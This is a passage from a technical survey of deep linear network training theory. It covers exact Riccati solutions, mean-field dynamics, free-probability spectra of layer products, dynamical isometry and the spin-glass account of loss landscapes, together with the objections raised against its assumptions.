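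Fukumizu wanted to explain overtraining, in which the error on new data rises again late in training. He considered linear networks with more hidden units than the target function needs, trained on noisy examples. The modes that come from the target have fixed strengths, while the strengths of those that come from noise shrink as 1/√N for N examples, so the network learns the noise modes last. For a period after it learns the target modes, the surplus hidden units have not yet fully fitted the noise. Fukumizu proved that the error on new data is lower during this period than at the end of training. In simulations with five inputs, three hidden units and five outputs, Fukumizu (1999, *Learning in neural networks and an integrable system*) found that the error rose late in training whenever the network had surplus units. The rise was larger when the target needed fewer hidden units, and there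 was no meaningful rise when it needed all three.

### What the Riccati solution requires

The method works only for networks with two weight matrices. With three or more, each layer's equation contains the product of all the others, and the equation for the products of neighbouring weights can no longer be written in terms of those products alone. The derivation also assumes whitened inputs, because otherwise the input correlation matrix appears inside the quadratic term.

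The λ-balanced condition restricts the layer widths. If λ is positive, W(2)^T W(2) must have full rank, so the network needs at least as many outputs as hidden units. If λ is negative, it needs at least as many inputs as hidden units. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and 10 outputs can therefore be λ-balanced only with λ = 0. Dominé and colleagues assume that the hidden width equals the smaller of the numbers of inputs and outputs. Fukumizu allowed a narrower hidden layer but required equal numbers of inputs and outputs, balanced layers and starting matrices of full rank. The starting rank matters because the solution can't raise the rank of M above that of V₀, so a network that starts with too low a rank may never learn some of the modes.

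Dominé and colleagues argue that ordinary random weights come close to the condition in wide networks. LeCun initialization gives each weight a variance of one over the number of units feeding into its layer. The average gap is then λI, where λ is the number of outputs divided by the number of hidden units, minus 1. For 160 inputs, 80 hidden units and 120 outputs, λ = 120/80 − 1 = 0.5. They show that each entry of the gap approaches its average as all the layers grow in proportion.

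This argument is weaker than it seems, because the number of entries also grows, and small deviations in many entries add up. In the example, W(1)W(1)^T is the identity on average, but in a large network of the same proportions its eigenvalues range from about 0.09 to 2.9. A random start is close to λ-balanced in the stricter sense only if the hidden layer is much narrower than both the input and the output. For most random networks, the Riccati solution is a guide to the effect of relative size but doesn't predict a particular run.

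### Deep, wide networks with random starting weights

*Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) handles any number of layers without requiring alignment, balance or whitened training data. But it describes a typical network rather than individual weights, and assumes that the width, input dimension and number of training examples are all very large and in fixed proportion. The starting weights and the inputs are random and Gaussian, and the main analysis has one output. The method, dynamical mean-field theory, comes from the physics of disordered magnets.

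The theory follows two signals in each hidden layer l at each training step t. The forward signal h_l(t) starts as the average of the training inputs, each weighted by its current error, and passes up through the weight matrices. The backward signal g_l(t) starts at the output weights and passes down through the transposed matrices. Each gradient step changes a weight matrix by a multiple of the backward signal above it times the forward signal below it. A weight matrix at step t is therefore its starting value W₀ plus a sum of such products from earlier steps. Applying it to the forward signal gives

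h_(l+1)(t) = W₀h_l(t)/√N + ηγ₀ Σ C_l(t,t′) g_(l+1)(t′),

where the sum runs over earlier steps t′, N is the width, η is the learning rate and γ₀ is a constant that sets how rich the training is.

The correlation function C_l(t,t′) is the dot product of h_l(t) and h_l(t′) divided by N. It measures how similar the layer's forward signals are at two training steps. A second correlation function does the same for the backward signal. For large N these functions hardly vary from one random initialization to another, so we can treat them as non-random. The loss is also a correlation function, since it is the average square of the remaining error.

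The term W₀h_l(t) is harder because h_l(t) depends on the random matrix W₀. Earlier backward signals passed down through W₀^T and changed the weights below. A signal g that goes down through W₀^T and returns through W₀ becomes W₀W₀^T g/N, which equals g on average, plus noise. If it returned through an independent random matrix instead, its average would be zero. Each layer's forward signal therefore includes a contribution from its own earlier backward signals.

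The response function R_l(t,t′) measures the size of this trace. It is the average change in the forward signal of a unit in layer l at step t after a small kick to its backward signal at an earlier step t′. With it, the term splits into two parts:

W₀h_l(t)/√N = Gaussian noise + Σ R_l(t,t′) g_(l+1)(t′).

The noise has the correlations C_l. A signal from layer l+1 changes what layer l does later, and that change returns to layer l+1 as a memory of the earlier signal. A matching response function describes influence in the other direction. Given these functions, the units within a layer are statistically independent, so one representative unit per layer is enough to recompute the correlation and response functions. A solution of the theory is a set of functions that this calculation reproduces. Although the starting matrices are independent, the layers are still coupled, entirely through these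 functions.

Bordelon and Pehlevan compared the resulting curves with simulations, mostly of networks with four hidden layers and therefore five weight matrices. The theory matched the training and test losses for different widths and dataset sizes. It also explains how the best learning rate depends on width. If γ₀ stays fixed as the width grows, wider networks learn faster and the best learning rate hardly changes. In the other common scaling, the neural tangent parameterization, γ₀ shrinks as one over the square root of the width, so wide networks become lazy and the best learning rate increases with width. For very rich training with five weight matrices, a simple scaling argument gives a largest stable learning rate proportional to N^(3/4), where N is the width, so a network 16 times as wide can train stably at a rate 8 times as high.

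The theory splits the test error into a part that would remain after averaging over many networks and datasets, a part caused by limited width, and a part caused by limited data. When the network sees the same examples repeatedly, its test loss can reach a minimum and then rise, as in Fukumizu's analysis. When it sees new examples at every step, wider networks and larger batches always do better.

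Plain deep networks have no useful infinite-depth limit, so the theory uses residual networks for that limit. If the part that each layer adds shrinks as one over the square root of the depth, both the theory and the simulations show a best learning rate that barely changes with depth. Without this scaling, it changes by several orders of magnitude. However, each pair of layers in a residual network needs its own response functions, so the computation needed to solve the equations grows with the square of the depth. For all these networks, the computation also grows quickly with the number of training steps.

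When the input variances fall off as a power law, the loss falls as a power of training time. The exponent depends on β, which measures how easy the task is and is smaller for tasks that depend more on low-variance directions. A lazy network's loss falls as t^(−β). A wide, rich network's loss falls as t^(−2β/(1+β)) if β is below 1, and as t^(−β) otherwise. For β = 0.5, the decay exponent is 0.5 in the lazy network and 0.67 in the rich one. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that this improvement is the same for any depth of two or more weight matrices, but Watanabe and colleagues found larger exponents in deeper networks. The difference may come from initialization, since Watanabe and colleagues start from very small weights, while Bordelon and Pehlevan use random weights of ordinary size in a very wide network.

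### Exact solutions for parts of training

Two studies from 2026 obtain explicit formulas without aligned weights by simplifying another part of the problem. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study when a network comes to represent a concept as a consistent direction. Their examples vary in shape (circle or square) and colour (red or blue). The direction from circle to square should be the same for red objects as for blue ones, and their abstraction score is the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

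They assume that the last layer is always at its optimum for the current hidden representation, as if it learned infinitely fast. They also assume a symmetry in the data and the starting representation: relabelling the shapes or the colours, or swapping examples within a class, leaves all the similarities between examples unchanged. The hidden representation then separates into modes with their own equations. Let k be the strength of a mode in the hidden representation, and x and y its strengths in the inputs and targets, all measured from the similarities between examples. In suitable units,

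dk/dt = 2kxy / (1 + k)².

The solution is ½k² + 2k + ln k = 2xyt plus a constant. Late in training the first term dominates the left side, so k ≈ 2√(xyt), which at any given time is proportional to √(xy).

The score depends on two modes, one for shape and one for the interaction between shape and colour, which bends the shape direction differently for each colour. Let r be the ratio of the interaction mode's strength to the shape mode's, in the inputs or in the targets. The final score is

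(1 − √(r_inputs r_targets)) / (1 + √(r_inputs r_targets)).

With r = 1 in the inputs, which corresponds to a score of zero, and r = 0.04 in the targets, the network ends at a score of 0.67. It reaches a perfect score only if the interaction is absent from the inputs or from the targets. Yang and colleagues extend the theory to any depth and find that deeper networks reach higher scores. They analyse the case where the last layer learns at a finite speed and report that the main qualitative behaviour remains.

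Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, study a single gradient step from random weights in an infinitely wide network with one output. The analysis needs no assumption of balance, and the inputs need not be white. Before the step, the similarities between the hidden responses to different examples are the same in every hidden layer as in the inputs. The step adds one new component to these similarities, which points along the correlation between inputs and targets. In hidden layer l its size is proportional to the learning rate squared times

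1² + 2² + … + l².

The component in the fourth hidden layer is therefore 30 times as large as the one in the first. This gives an exact form for the first moment of the early alignment with the data, which begins most strongly in the later layers.

They then asked whether the new features help on unseen data, by fitting a linear regression with a penalty on large weights to the features of a given layer. The step multiplies the predictions of the same regression on the original features by a constant of at least 1, which undoes some of the shrinkage caused by the penalty. If the inputs have equal variance in all directions, no choice of step and penalty beats the best regression on the original features. The step can help if one input direction has much higher variance than the rest and the target depends on it. For example, with five times as many input dimensions as examples and a variance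 21 times as high in that direction, the step is guaranteed to help if the squared effect of that direction on the target is between 0.09 and 0.58 times the noise variance.

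## Treating the layers as independent random matrices

At the start of training, we can study each layer alone and then recombine the results. This requires wide layers and independently drawn weights, because such matrices are free in the sense of free probability, but training destroys this property.

### Freeness

Two large matrices are free if their singular directions have no systematic relation to each other. For example, two wide layers might each have half of their singular values equal to 3 and half equal to 1, with a random rotation between them. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the result depended on the angle of the rotation. Wide layers have many such angles, and for almost every random rotation they are spread evenly between 0 and 90 degrees, so the product's spectrum (its set of singular values) is predictable. Its squared singular values lie between 1 and 81, with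 mean 25 and variance 800.

Statistical independence alone does not guarantee this. Suppose both layers are diagonal, with each diagonal entry set to 3 or 1 by an independent coin toss. The matrices are independent, but their singular directions coincide, and the variance is 1,056 instead of 800. Gaussian matrices and random orthogonal matrices avoid the problem because they have no preferred directions.

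*Tensor Programs III* (Yang, 2020) formally defines asymptotic freeness using average eigenvalues. Centring a polynomial in one matrix and its transpose means subtracting its average eigenvalue times the identity. Two matrices are asymptotically free if every product of such centred polynomials, with neighbouring factors coming from different matrices, has an average eigenvalue that tends to zero as the width grows.

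### From the layers' spectra to the product's

Free probability, the branch of mathematics that studies this property, combines the layers through a function called the S-transform. Let m₁, m₂, … be the averages of the first, second and higher powers of a layer's squared singular values. The calculation starts from

M(x) = m₁/x + m₂/x² + …

and its inverse function χ, defined by M(χ(z)) = z. The S-transform is

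S(z) = (1 + z) / (z χ(z)).

For free matrices, the S-transform of the product is the product of the S-transforms. Inverting the transform then gives the spectrum of the whole network. The order of the layers does not affect the result.

For a square Gaussian layer of width N whose entries have variance 1/N, the averages m₁, m₂, m₃, … are 1, 2, 5, 14 and so on, and the steps give

χ(z) = (1 + z)² / z and S(z) = 1/(1 + z).

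A product of L such layers has S(z) = 1/(1 + z)^L, so

χ(z) = (1 + z)^(L+1) / z.

For small z, every χ expands as m₁/z + m₂/m₁ + …. Here the expansion is 1/z + (L + 1) + …, so the squared singular values of the product have mean 1 and variance L.

The largest squared singular value also follows from χ. For x above that value, M(x) falls steadily as x grows, so χ falls as z rises from zero, and it stops falling at the upper edge of the spectrum. This happens at z = 1/L, where χ equals

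(L + 1)^(L+1) / L^L.

The table compares this edge with its value for aligned Gaussian layers, where the layers' largest singular values would multiply. The last column is the geometric mean of the product's singular values, which is e^(−L/2) in both cases because the determinant of a product is the product of the determinants.

| L | Variance of the squared singular values | Largest squared singular value | The same if the layers were aligned | Geometric mean of the singular values |
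|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.75 | 16 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 3 | 9.48 | 64 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 10 | 28.5 | about 1 million | 0.0067 |
| 100 | 100 | 273 | 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ | 2 × 10⁻²² |

The largest squared singular value of the product grows only in proportion to depth when the layers are free, but exponentially when they are aligned. A product of ten free Gaussian layers still distorts its input badly, stretching one direction by a factor of 5.3 and shrinking a typical one to less than a hundredth of its length.

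The singular values of a random orthogonal layer are all 1, so its S-transform is 1. The S-transform of the product is therefore also 1, and all the product's singular values are 1 at any depth. The theory isn't needed here, since a product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal.

The mean and variance can be found without the full calculation. Near z = 0 the S-transform is approximately (1 − rz)/m₁, where m₁ is the mean and r is the relative variance, the variance divided by the squared mean. Multiplying S-transforms therefore multiplies the means and adds the relative variances. In the example with singular values of 3 and 1, the squared singular values of each layer have mean 5 and relative variance 0.64. Those of the product have mean 25 and relative variance 1.28, so their variance is 1.28 × 25² = 800, as given above.

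These formulas hold for infinite width at a fixed depth, so *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) takes the width to infinity before the depth. A network whose depth is comparable to its width can deviate from them.

### Orthogonal and Gaussian starts

The spectrum of the product matters for training because each layer's update is the error matrix multiplied by the transposed products of the layers above and below it. If those products shrink most directions and greatly stretch a few, most components of the error hardly change the weights, and the few stretched components limit the step size.

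Saxe and colleagues demonstrated the effect with the deep linear MNIST networks from their test of aligned starts. They compared three starts: independent random weights scaled so that a typical vector keeps its length, a random orthogonal matrix in every layer, and unsupervised pretraining. The number of training steps needed grew with depth for scaled random weights but not for orthogonal weights, whose curve was indistinguishable from the one for pretraining. The difference between scaled random and orthogonal weights was modest for about six layers and became large only in much deeper networks.

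At the time, Saxe and colleagues had no formula for the singular value spectrum of a product of Gaussian matrices, so they computed it numerically from 500 random products of matrices of width 1,000. Most singular values were close to zero, while a few were very large. The scaled random weights preserve the length of a typical vector only on average over these extremes.

They proposed a stricter condition, dynamical isometry, which requires as many of the Jacobian's singular values as possible to be close to the same constant. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs, which for a linear network is the product W. Orthogonal initial weights satisfy the condition exactly, and pretraining satisfies it approximately.

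Orthogonal initialization also comes close to the aligned initialization used in the exact solutions. Square orthogonal layers are balanced because W^T W and WW^T are both the identity. Their singular values are all equal, so any set of perpendicular directions can serve as singular vectors, and neighbouring layers can always share them. The only missing condition is that the network's output directions match the data's modes. Layers can therefore be independent as matrices and still aligned with each other, but only because each layer scales all directions equally.

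### Nonlinear networks

In a nonlinear network the Jacobian also contains the slopes of the activation functions. It is

J = D(L) W(L) ⋯ D(1) W(1),

where D(l) is a diagonal matrix with the slope at each hidden unit of layer l. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, assumed that all these matrices are free and multiplied their S-transforms.

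With rectified linear units, the slope is 1 for a fraction p = 1/2 of the units and 0 for the rest. A hard tanh is linear between −1 and 1 and flat outside, so its slope is 1 for a fraction p that approaches 1 when the signals are small. In both cases the slopes add a relative variance of (1 − p)/p per layer. A Gaussian weight matrix adds another 1 per layer, and an orthogonal one adds 0. With the weights scaled so that the mean squared singular value is 1, the variances after 100 layers are as follows.

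| Activation function | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| None (linear network) | 100 | 0 |
| Rectified linear units, p = 0.5 | 200 | 100 |
| Hard tanh, p = 0.99 | 101 | 1.01 |

Networks of rectified linear units therefore cannot achieve dynamical isometry with either kind of weights. Hard tanh networks can, but only with orthogonal weights and signals small enough to keep nearly all the units in their linear range, which means the network starts out almost linear.

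Pennington and colleagues tested the consequences on CIFAR-10 images, using fully connected networks with 200 layers of 400 units. The best-conditioned network, with tanh units and orthogonal weights, learned several orders of magnitude faster than networks of rectified linear units. This ranking was the same for all four optimizers they tried. Orthogonal weights made a clear difference only for the tanh network that started close to linear, as the theory predicts. The number of steps needed to reach about 25 percent accuracy grew as the square root of the depth, whereas in the linear case it does not depend on depth. Because 25 percent is a low threshold, the result is only weak evidence about later training.

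The assumption behind the calculation was not obvious, because the slopes in D(l) depend on the weights in all the layers up to l. Yang proved that, at infinite width, random Gaussian weight matrices are free from the diagonal matrices computed with them, for almost any architecture. *Asymptotic Freeness of Layerwise Jacobians Caused by Invariance of Multilayer Perceptron* (2021) proved the corresponding result for orthogonal weights. These results justify the formulas for the start of training.

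Modern networks reduce the distortion with residual blocks. In the linear case the matrix of a block is I + βG, where G is a random matrix and β sets the strength of the block. If G is Gaussian with entries of variance 1/N, the relative variance per block is

(2β² + β⁴) / (1 + β²)².

With β = 1 this is 0.75, which adds up to 75 over 100 blocks. With β = 1/√L the total stays near 2 at any depth. The drawback of a small β, according to Everett's *Transforming Rank* (2026), is that most of the signal bypasses the blocks and the network behaves like a collection of shallow networks rather than a deep one. Many leading models keep β = 1 and rely on normalization layers to rescale the signals. In Everett's experiments, the effective rank of the Jacobian at initialization predicted which networks could be trained on CIFAR-10.

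### Why training breaks the assumption

Freeness requires the layers' directions to be unrelated, but every gradient step makes them depend on each other. With two weight matrices, each layer's update is the error matrix multiplied by the transpose of the other layer. After one step, W(1) therefore includes a term that depends on W(2), so the two matrices are no longer independent even if their initial values were.

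The effect is strongest in the directions that the network learns. Suppose a network with 1,000 hidden units has learned a mode with a singular value of 3 in each layer. The two layers' hidden directions coincide, so the mode strength is 3 × 3 = 9. If the directions were unrelated, they would typically overlap by about 0.03, and the mode strength would be about 0.3.

A few learned modes nevertheless barely affect the spectrum as a whole, because ten modes in this network involve only 1 percent of the hidden directions. In the limit of infinite width, a fixed number of aligned directions does not change the distribution of singular values. A network can therefore pass a test of freeness that averages over all directions while its layers are tightly aligned in the directions that determine its output.

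Suppose two layers of width 1,000 each have one squared singular value of 10 and the rest equal to 1, and the directions of the two large values coincide. The average squared singular value of the product is then only 8 percent higher than freeness predicts, but the largest is 100, compared with about 10 if the directions were unrelated.

Some properties predicted by assuming independent layers can persist after training makes the layers dependent. Pennington and colleagues found that networks that started with dynamical isometry kept it for some time during training. The tanh networks that kept it longest and learned fastest started slightly short of perfect isometry. The S-transform calculation can therefore help in choosing initial weights, even though it does not describe the weights once training begins.

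More recently, *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (Dadoun, Hayou and colleagues, 2025) relaxed the assumption that the weights within each layer are independent. It considers products of weight matrices interleaved with random on-off slopes. It proves that, at fixed depth and infinite width, the largest singular value is the same as for independent Gaussian weights if the covariance between any two weights in a layer shrinks faster than n^(−5/2), where n is the width. At n = 1,000, n^(−5/2) is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, compared with a variance of 0.002 for each weight. The result extends to sparse networks after suitable rescaling. It still requires the layers to be independent of each other, so it does not cover the correlations that gradient descent creates between them.

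### Independent backward weights

A related assumption, called gradient independence, concerns a single weight matrix W. The forward pass multiplies signals by W, and the backward pass, which computes the gradients, multiplies error signals by W^T. Theorists often calculate as if the backward pass used a fresh random matrix, independent of W.

The independence assumption is false in general, even before training. If the random entries of W have variance 1/n, a vector x multiplied by W and then by W^T becomes x plus noise, as in Bordelon and Pehlevan's theory. Treating W^T as independent of W keeps the noise but drops x.

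Yang gives a condition, the Simple GIA Check, under which the assumption still leads to correct results. It has two requirements:

- No weight matrix in the network is the transpose of another.
- The output layer has random weights with mean zero, drawn independently of all other weights, and the network does not use them anywhere else.

If both conditions hold, the assumption gives the correct neural tangent kernel at infinite width. The kernel depends on the backward pass only through dot products of gradients. Because the output weights are random, these dot products reduce to averages over the Jacobian, in which the returning parts cancel. *Scaling Limits of Wide Neural Networks with Weight Sharing* (2019) had already justified the assumption in this setting by a different argument.

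Yang's counterexample has a fixed output layer. The network multiplies a vector x of all ones by a random matrix W, squares each entry of the result, and outputs the average of the squares. Up to a factor of n, the gradient with respect to x is 2W^T W x. Its entries average 2, but they would average 0 under the independence assumption. The network fails the check because its output weights are all positive and not random.

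An autoencoder whose second matrix is the transpose of its first also fails the check. A deep linear network with an aligned initialization fails too, because the directions of its last layer must match those of the layer below. Yang's theory still gives the correct kernel for networks that fail, but the calculation has to include the returning part.

The check covers the kernel at initialization. In lazy training the kernel stays almost constant, so the same calculation describes the whole run. In rich training the kernel changes because the layers become correlated, and neither this assumption nor freeness between layers is still reliable.

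### Freeness in the Hessian

Researchers have also used freeness for the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to all the weights, and its negative eigenvalues correspond to directions in which the loss curves downwards. For squared error it is a sum of two matrices,

H = H₀ + H₁.

H₀ depends only on the first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. H₁ contains the second derivatives, multiplied by the remaining errors, so it is zero when the network fits the data exactly.

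In *Geometry of Neural Network Loss Surfaces via Random Matrix Theory*, Pennington and Bahri (2017) assumed that the two parts of the Hessian are free. The spectrum of their sum then follows from their separate spectra, by a rule for addition that corresponds to the S-transform for multiplication. For critical points (where the gradient is zero) with few negative eigenvalues, they predicted that the number of negative eigenvalues grows as the loss to the power 3/2. Their simulations supported this prediction.

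Agreement on this count does not show that the two parts are free. Both depend on the same weights and data, and in a deep linear network they can have the same eigenvectors. For example, suppose there are two layers with one weight each, a and b, where a = b, the mode strength is u = a² and the data strength is s. Both parts then have the eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the Hessian has eigenvalues 3u − s and s − u. With s = 1 and u = 0.1, these are −0.7 and 0.9, but they would be −0.81 and 1.01 if the eigenvectors of the two parts were 45 degrees apart.

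Later work replaced the assumption with one about eigenvectors. *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory* (2022) instead splits the Hessian estimated on a finite batch of data into the true Hessian and noise. It assumes that the eigenvectors of the noise are spread evenly over all directions, a property called quantum unique ergodicity. Baskerville (2023), in *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks*, derives the addition rule for spectra from that property. This assumption is more plausible for sampling noise than for two parts of the same loss, but the derivation does not justify the earlier split.

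The original model is still used as a benchmark. *Free Decompression with Algebraic Spectral Curves* (2026) uses it to test a method for estimating the spectrum of a large matrix from a smaller part of it. The 6,000 by 6,000 test matrix came from the model, not from a trained network, so the result supports the method but provides no new evidence about real Hessians.

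## What Choromanska and colleagues assumed

The 2015 theory of Choromanska and colleagues also assumes independence, but not between the weight matrices, and it does not use freeness. They turned the loss of a network of rectified linear units into the energy of a spin glass, a physicists' model of a magnet whose spins point in irregular directions. They then applied known results about the minima and saddle points of that energy, rather than solving each layer and recombining the results. Their theory describes the loss landscape, which is the loss as a function of the weights. It contains no learning rate, starting weights or training time, so it cannot predict a learning curve.

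### The output as a sum over paths

For a given input, each rectified linear unit is either on or off, so the output of a network with L weight matrices and one output unit is a sum over paths:

y = Σ x A w₁w₂⋯w_L.

For each path, x is the value of the input unit where the path starts, w₁ to w_L are the weights along it, and A is 1 if every unit on the path is on and 0 otherwise. Apart from a constant scaling factor, which Choromanska and colleagues include, the formula is exact. (They write H for L.)

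A network has far more paths than weights. With 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output, there are 20,100 weights and a million paths. Each first-layer weight lies on 100 paths and each last-layer weight on 10,000, so the terms of the sum depend heavily on one another.

### From the network to a spin glass

The remaining steps are approximations. Choromanska and colleagues first assume the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1, and they give every path its own independent draw. In the example, a million independent numbers replace the 100 values the network receives. The result is the decoupled model.

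Decoupling removes the effect of alignment between layers, which in a real network can make paths systematically reinforce or cancel each other. Consider a linear network with one input x and two hidden units, with weights of 1 from the input to both units. If the two output weights are 1 and 1, the output is 2x. If they are 1 and −1, the paths cancel and the output is always 0. In the decoupled model, the two paths carry independent draws x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1, so the output is x₁ + x₂ or x₁ − x₂, and its variance is 2 in both cases.

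Choromanska and colleagues next assume that each on-off state A is a random variable that is 1 with probability ρ, independently of the inputs, and they average the output over these variables. In a real network, the input and the weights determine which paths are active, and all paths through a unit switch off together. Averaging replaces every A with the constant ρ, which removes the nonlinearity. For example, a single rectified linear unit with an input weight of 1 outputs max(0, x), which averages 0.40 over standard Gaussian inputs. With ρ = ½, the averaged unit outputs x/2, which averages 0 over the same inputs.

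Two further assumptions remove the distinction between layers. One, called redundancy, is that a network with far fewer distinct weight values can make nearly the same predictions. If the reduced network classifies a fraction ε of the examples differently, the correlation between the two networks' predictions is at least (1 − 2ε)/(1 + 2ε), which is 0.82 for ε = 5 percent.

The uniformity assumption is that these values are spread evenly over the connections, so that every ordered combination of L values occurs on about the same number of paths. If that number varies by at most a factor of c in either direction, the output has a correlation of at least 1/c² with that of a perfectly even network, which guarantees only 0.25 for c = 2.

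Choromanska and colleagues then choose the number of distinct values, Λ, so that each ordered combination occurs exactly once. This makes Λ the L-th root of the number of paths. In the example, Λ is 100, so these values replace 20,100 weights, a reduction of 99.5 percent. The experiments they cite found that up to 95 percent of the weights were redundant.

After this step, the model has one common pool of weights instead of L matrices. A path in the real network takes exactly one weight from each layer, but in the model the same weight can appear at both the first and last positions of a path, or at every position. The model therefore has no counterpart to quantities such as the layer gap and the overlap between neighbouring layers.

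The analysis also needs a loss that is linear in the output, y. For the absolute error, Choromanska and colleagues label the two classes S and −S, where S is the largest value the output can reach, so the error is S − y or S + y. The hinge loss is zero once the network classifies an example correctly by a sufficient margin, and they assume that whether it is zero is random and independent of the output. Because the Gaussian inputs are symmetric around zero, the sign of the label makes no difference, and the label drops out of the loss. The inputs also belong to a single random example, not a training set.

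Finally, the squares of the Λ weights must average 1 after rescaling. Without this spherical constraint the energy would have no minimum, since doubling every weight multiplies it by 2^L. Apart from constants, the loss is now

Λ^(−(L−1)/2) Σ x(i₁, …, i_L) w(i₁)⋯w(i_L),

where each index runs over the whole pool. This is the energy of the spherical spin glass with L-spin interactions. The weights play the role of the spins, and the random path inputs are the strengths of the interactions between them.

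### The band of low critical points

Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý had already counted the critical points of this energy for large Λ. They sorted the points by index, the number of independent directions in which the energy curves downwards, so a local minimum has index 0.

Choromanska and colleagues apply these results to the decoupled network. With overwhelming probability, every critical point whose index stays fixed as Λ grows has an energy below the threshold

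−2√((L−1)/L) Λ,

which is −1.63Λ for three weight matrices. The critical points above the threshold are saddles with very many descending directions. The band between the lowest possible energy and the threshold has layers of its own. The lowest layer contains only local minima, the next also contains saddles of index 1, the one after that saddles of index 2, and so on. For L = 3 the lowest energy is −1.657Λ and the first saddles appear at about −1.653Λ.

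The table gives the two edges of the band, calculated from the formulas in the paper.

| L | Threshold, divided by −Λ | Lowest energy, divided by −Λ | Threshold as a share of the lowest energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.414 | 1.414 | 100% |
| 3 | 1.633 | 1.657 | 99% |
| 4 | 1.732 | 1.794 | 97% |
| 10 | 1.897 | 2.135 | 89% |

Any minimum in the band is therefore nearly as good as the best one when L is small, but less so in deeper networks.

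The number of critical points grows exponentially with Λ. For L = 3 and Λ = 1,000, the formulas give about e^347 critical points with negative energy, of which only about e^13 lie in the band. Within the band, local minima greatly outnumber saddles. Reaching the global minimum from another minimum requires crossing an energy barrier that grows in proportion to Λ, which takes an exponentially long time.

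None of this establishes where training ends. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that stochastic gradient descent reaches the band, and that the minima there have low test error. The spin glass has no labels and therefore no test error, so it cannot support the second part.

The first part holds for the spin glass itself under noisy dynamics. *The Threshold Energy of Low Temperature Langevin Dynamics* (Sellke, 2023) studies gradient descent with added random noise on the same energy. In the limit of weak noise, the energy reached in a fixed time is exactly the threshold, so the process stops at the top of the band and not near the global minimum. The proof does not cover gradient flow without noise. Small systems may not reach the threshold. *Spectral Gap Bounds for Langevin Dynamics in Mixed Spherical Spin Glasses* (2026) reports simulations with four-spin interactions and 60 variables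 in which the energy levelled off above it.

### The experiments

Choromanska and colleagues compared the spin glass with real networks. For each of several values of Λ between 25 and 500, they ran stochastic gradient descent on the spin-glass energy from 1,000 random starting points. When Λ was small, the runs often ended in poor minima. As Λ grew, the final energies concentrated around the threshold.

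They then trained 1,000 networks at each of five widths, from 25 to 500 hidden units, on MNIST images reduced to 10 by 10 pixels. Each network had one hidden layer and trained for 200 epochs. The final test losses also became more similar as the width increased, even after the authors rescaled them to make the averages comparable across widths.

This similarity is weak evidence for the spin-glass theory. A network with one hidden layer has L = 2, so the energy is a quadratic function of the weights. Its only local minima on the sphere are two opposite points, both global, and the band has zero width. The networks therefore could not show the layered structure that the theory predicts for L of 3 or more. The theory also concerns the training loss, whereas the histograms show the test loss. Many other models also produce outcomes that vary less in larger systems, so this pattern is not specific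 to the spin glass.

Choromanska and colleagues also checked that the networks had not stopped at high saddles. They computed the Hessian at the solutions for widths of 10 to 100, treating eigenvalues smaller than 0.001 in size as zero. At most about 1 percent of the eigenvalues were negative. A network with 25 hidden units has at least 2,500 weights, so 1 percent would be at least 25 directions of negative curvature. Simulated annealing, a random search that uses no gradients, did no better than stochastic gradient descent.

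Another experiment tested whether a lower training loss is worth pursuing. The table gives the correlation between training loss and test loss across the 1,000 networks of each width.

| Hidden units | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Choromanska and colleagues concluded that searching for the global minimum of a large network is of limited use. The correlation between training and test loss may have fallen in wide networks partly because their training losses differed less, which left less variation to correlate with the test loss.

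To test redundancy, they trained a network on part of MNIST with simulated annealing and allowed each weight only three values, −1, 0 and 1. Accuracy fell by less than 2.5 percent. This supports the claim that a network can work with few distinct weight values, but the experiment did not test whether those values are spread evenly over the connections, or whether the paths behave as if they had independent inputs.

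### Objections to the assumptions

Choromanska and colleagues described their assumptions as "possibly unrealistic". In the same year, Choromanska, LeCun and Ben Arous (2015), in *Open Problem*, asked which of the assumptions theorists could drop while keeping the connection to spin glasses. They listed seven and singled out two as unrealistic: that paths do not share inputs, and that a path's activity does not depend on the input. Littwin and Wolf (2016), in *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks*, wrote that the assumptions "are made for the sake of analysis and do not hold".

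Littwin and Wolf nevertheless applied the path sum to residual networks. Paths in these networks can skip layers, so the loss becomes a mixture of spin-glass energies with different numbers of interacting weights. The mixture depends on a number β, which grows with the size of the weights. In a deep network, nearly all of the mixture comes from paths that cross a fraction β/(1 + β) of the layers. With 100 layers, these paths cross about 33 layers for β = 0.5 and 67 for β = 2. Longer paths therefore become more important as the weights grow during training. This part of the analysis does not assume independent inputs, but it still assumes random path activity, redundancy and uniformity.

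*On the energy landscape of deep networks* (2015) also derived a spin-glass energy from a model of sparse networks. In that model, the activities of different paths are dependent, but every path has nearly the same probability of being active.

Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020), in *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, asked whether the result depends on rectified linear units. They approximated an arbitrary activation function by straight pieces and treated the choice of piece as random. The energy then gains an extra non-random term, but the bands and the exponential growth rates stay the same. They saw this as good news because the 2015 derivation does not depend on one activation function, and as bad news because its predictions barely change with a design choice that matters a great deal in practice.

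Baskerville and colleagues also tested random path activity directly. If each unit switched on at random with probability one half, nearly every unit would be on for between 49 and 51 percent of 10,000 inputs. They measured these shares in fully connected and convolutional networks, before and after training, on Gaussian data and on MNIST. For rectified linear units, the shares differed widely from one unit to another in most cases. They were fairly similar only in an untrained fully connected network with Gaussian data. The assumption held up better when they measured the share of units that each input switches on. This share varied little between inputs, except when a network trained on MNIST received random data. They concluded that realistic networks can clearly violate the assumption, and that it is most plausible before training.

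### Kawaguchi's bridge to deep linear networks

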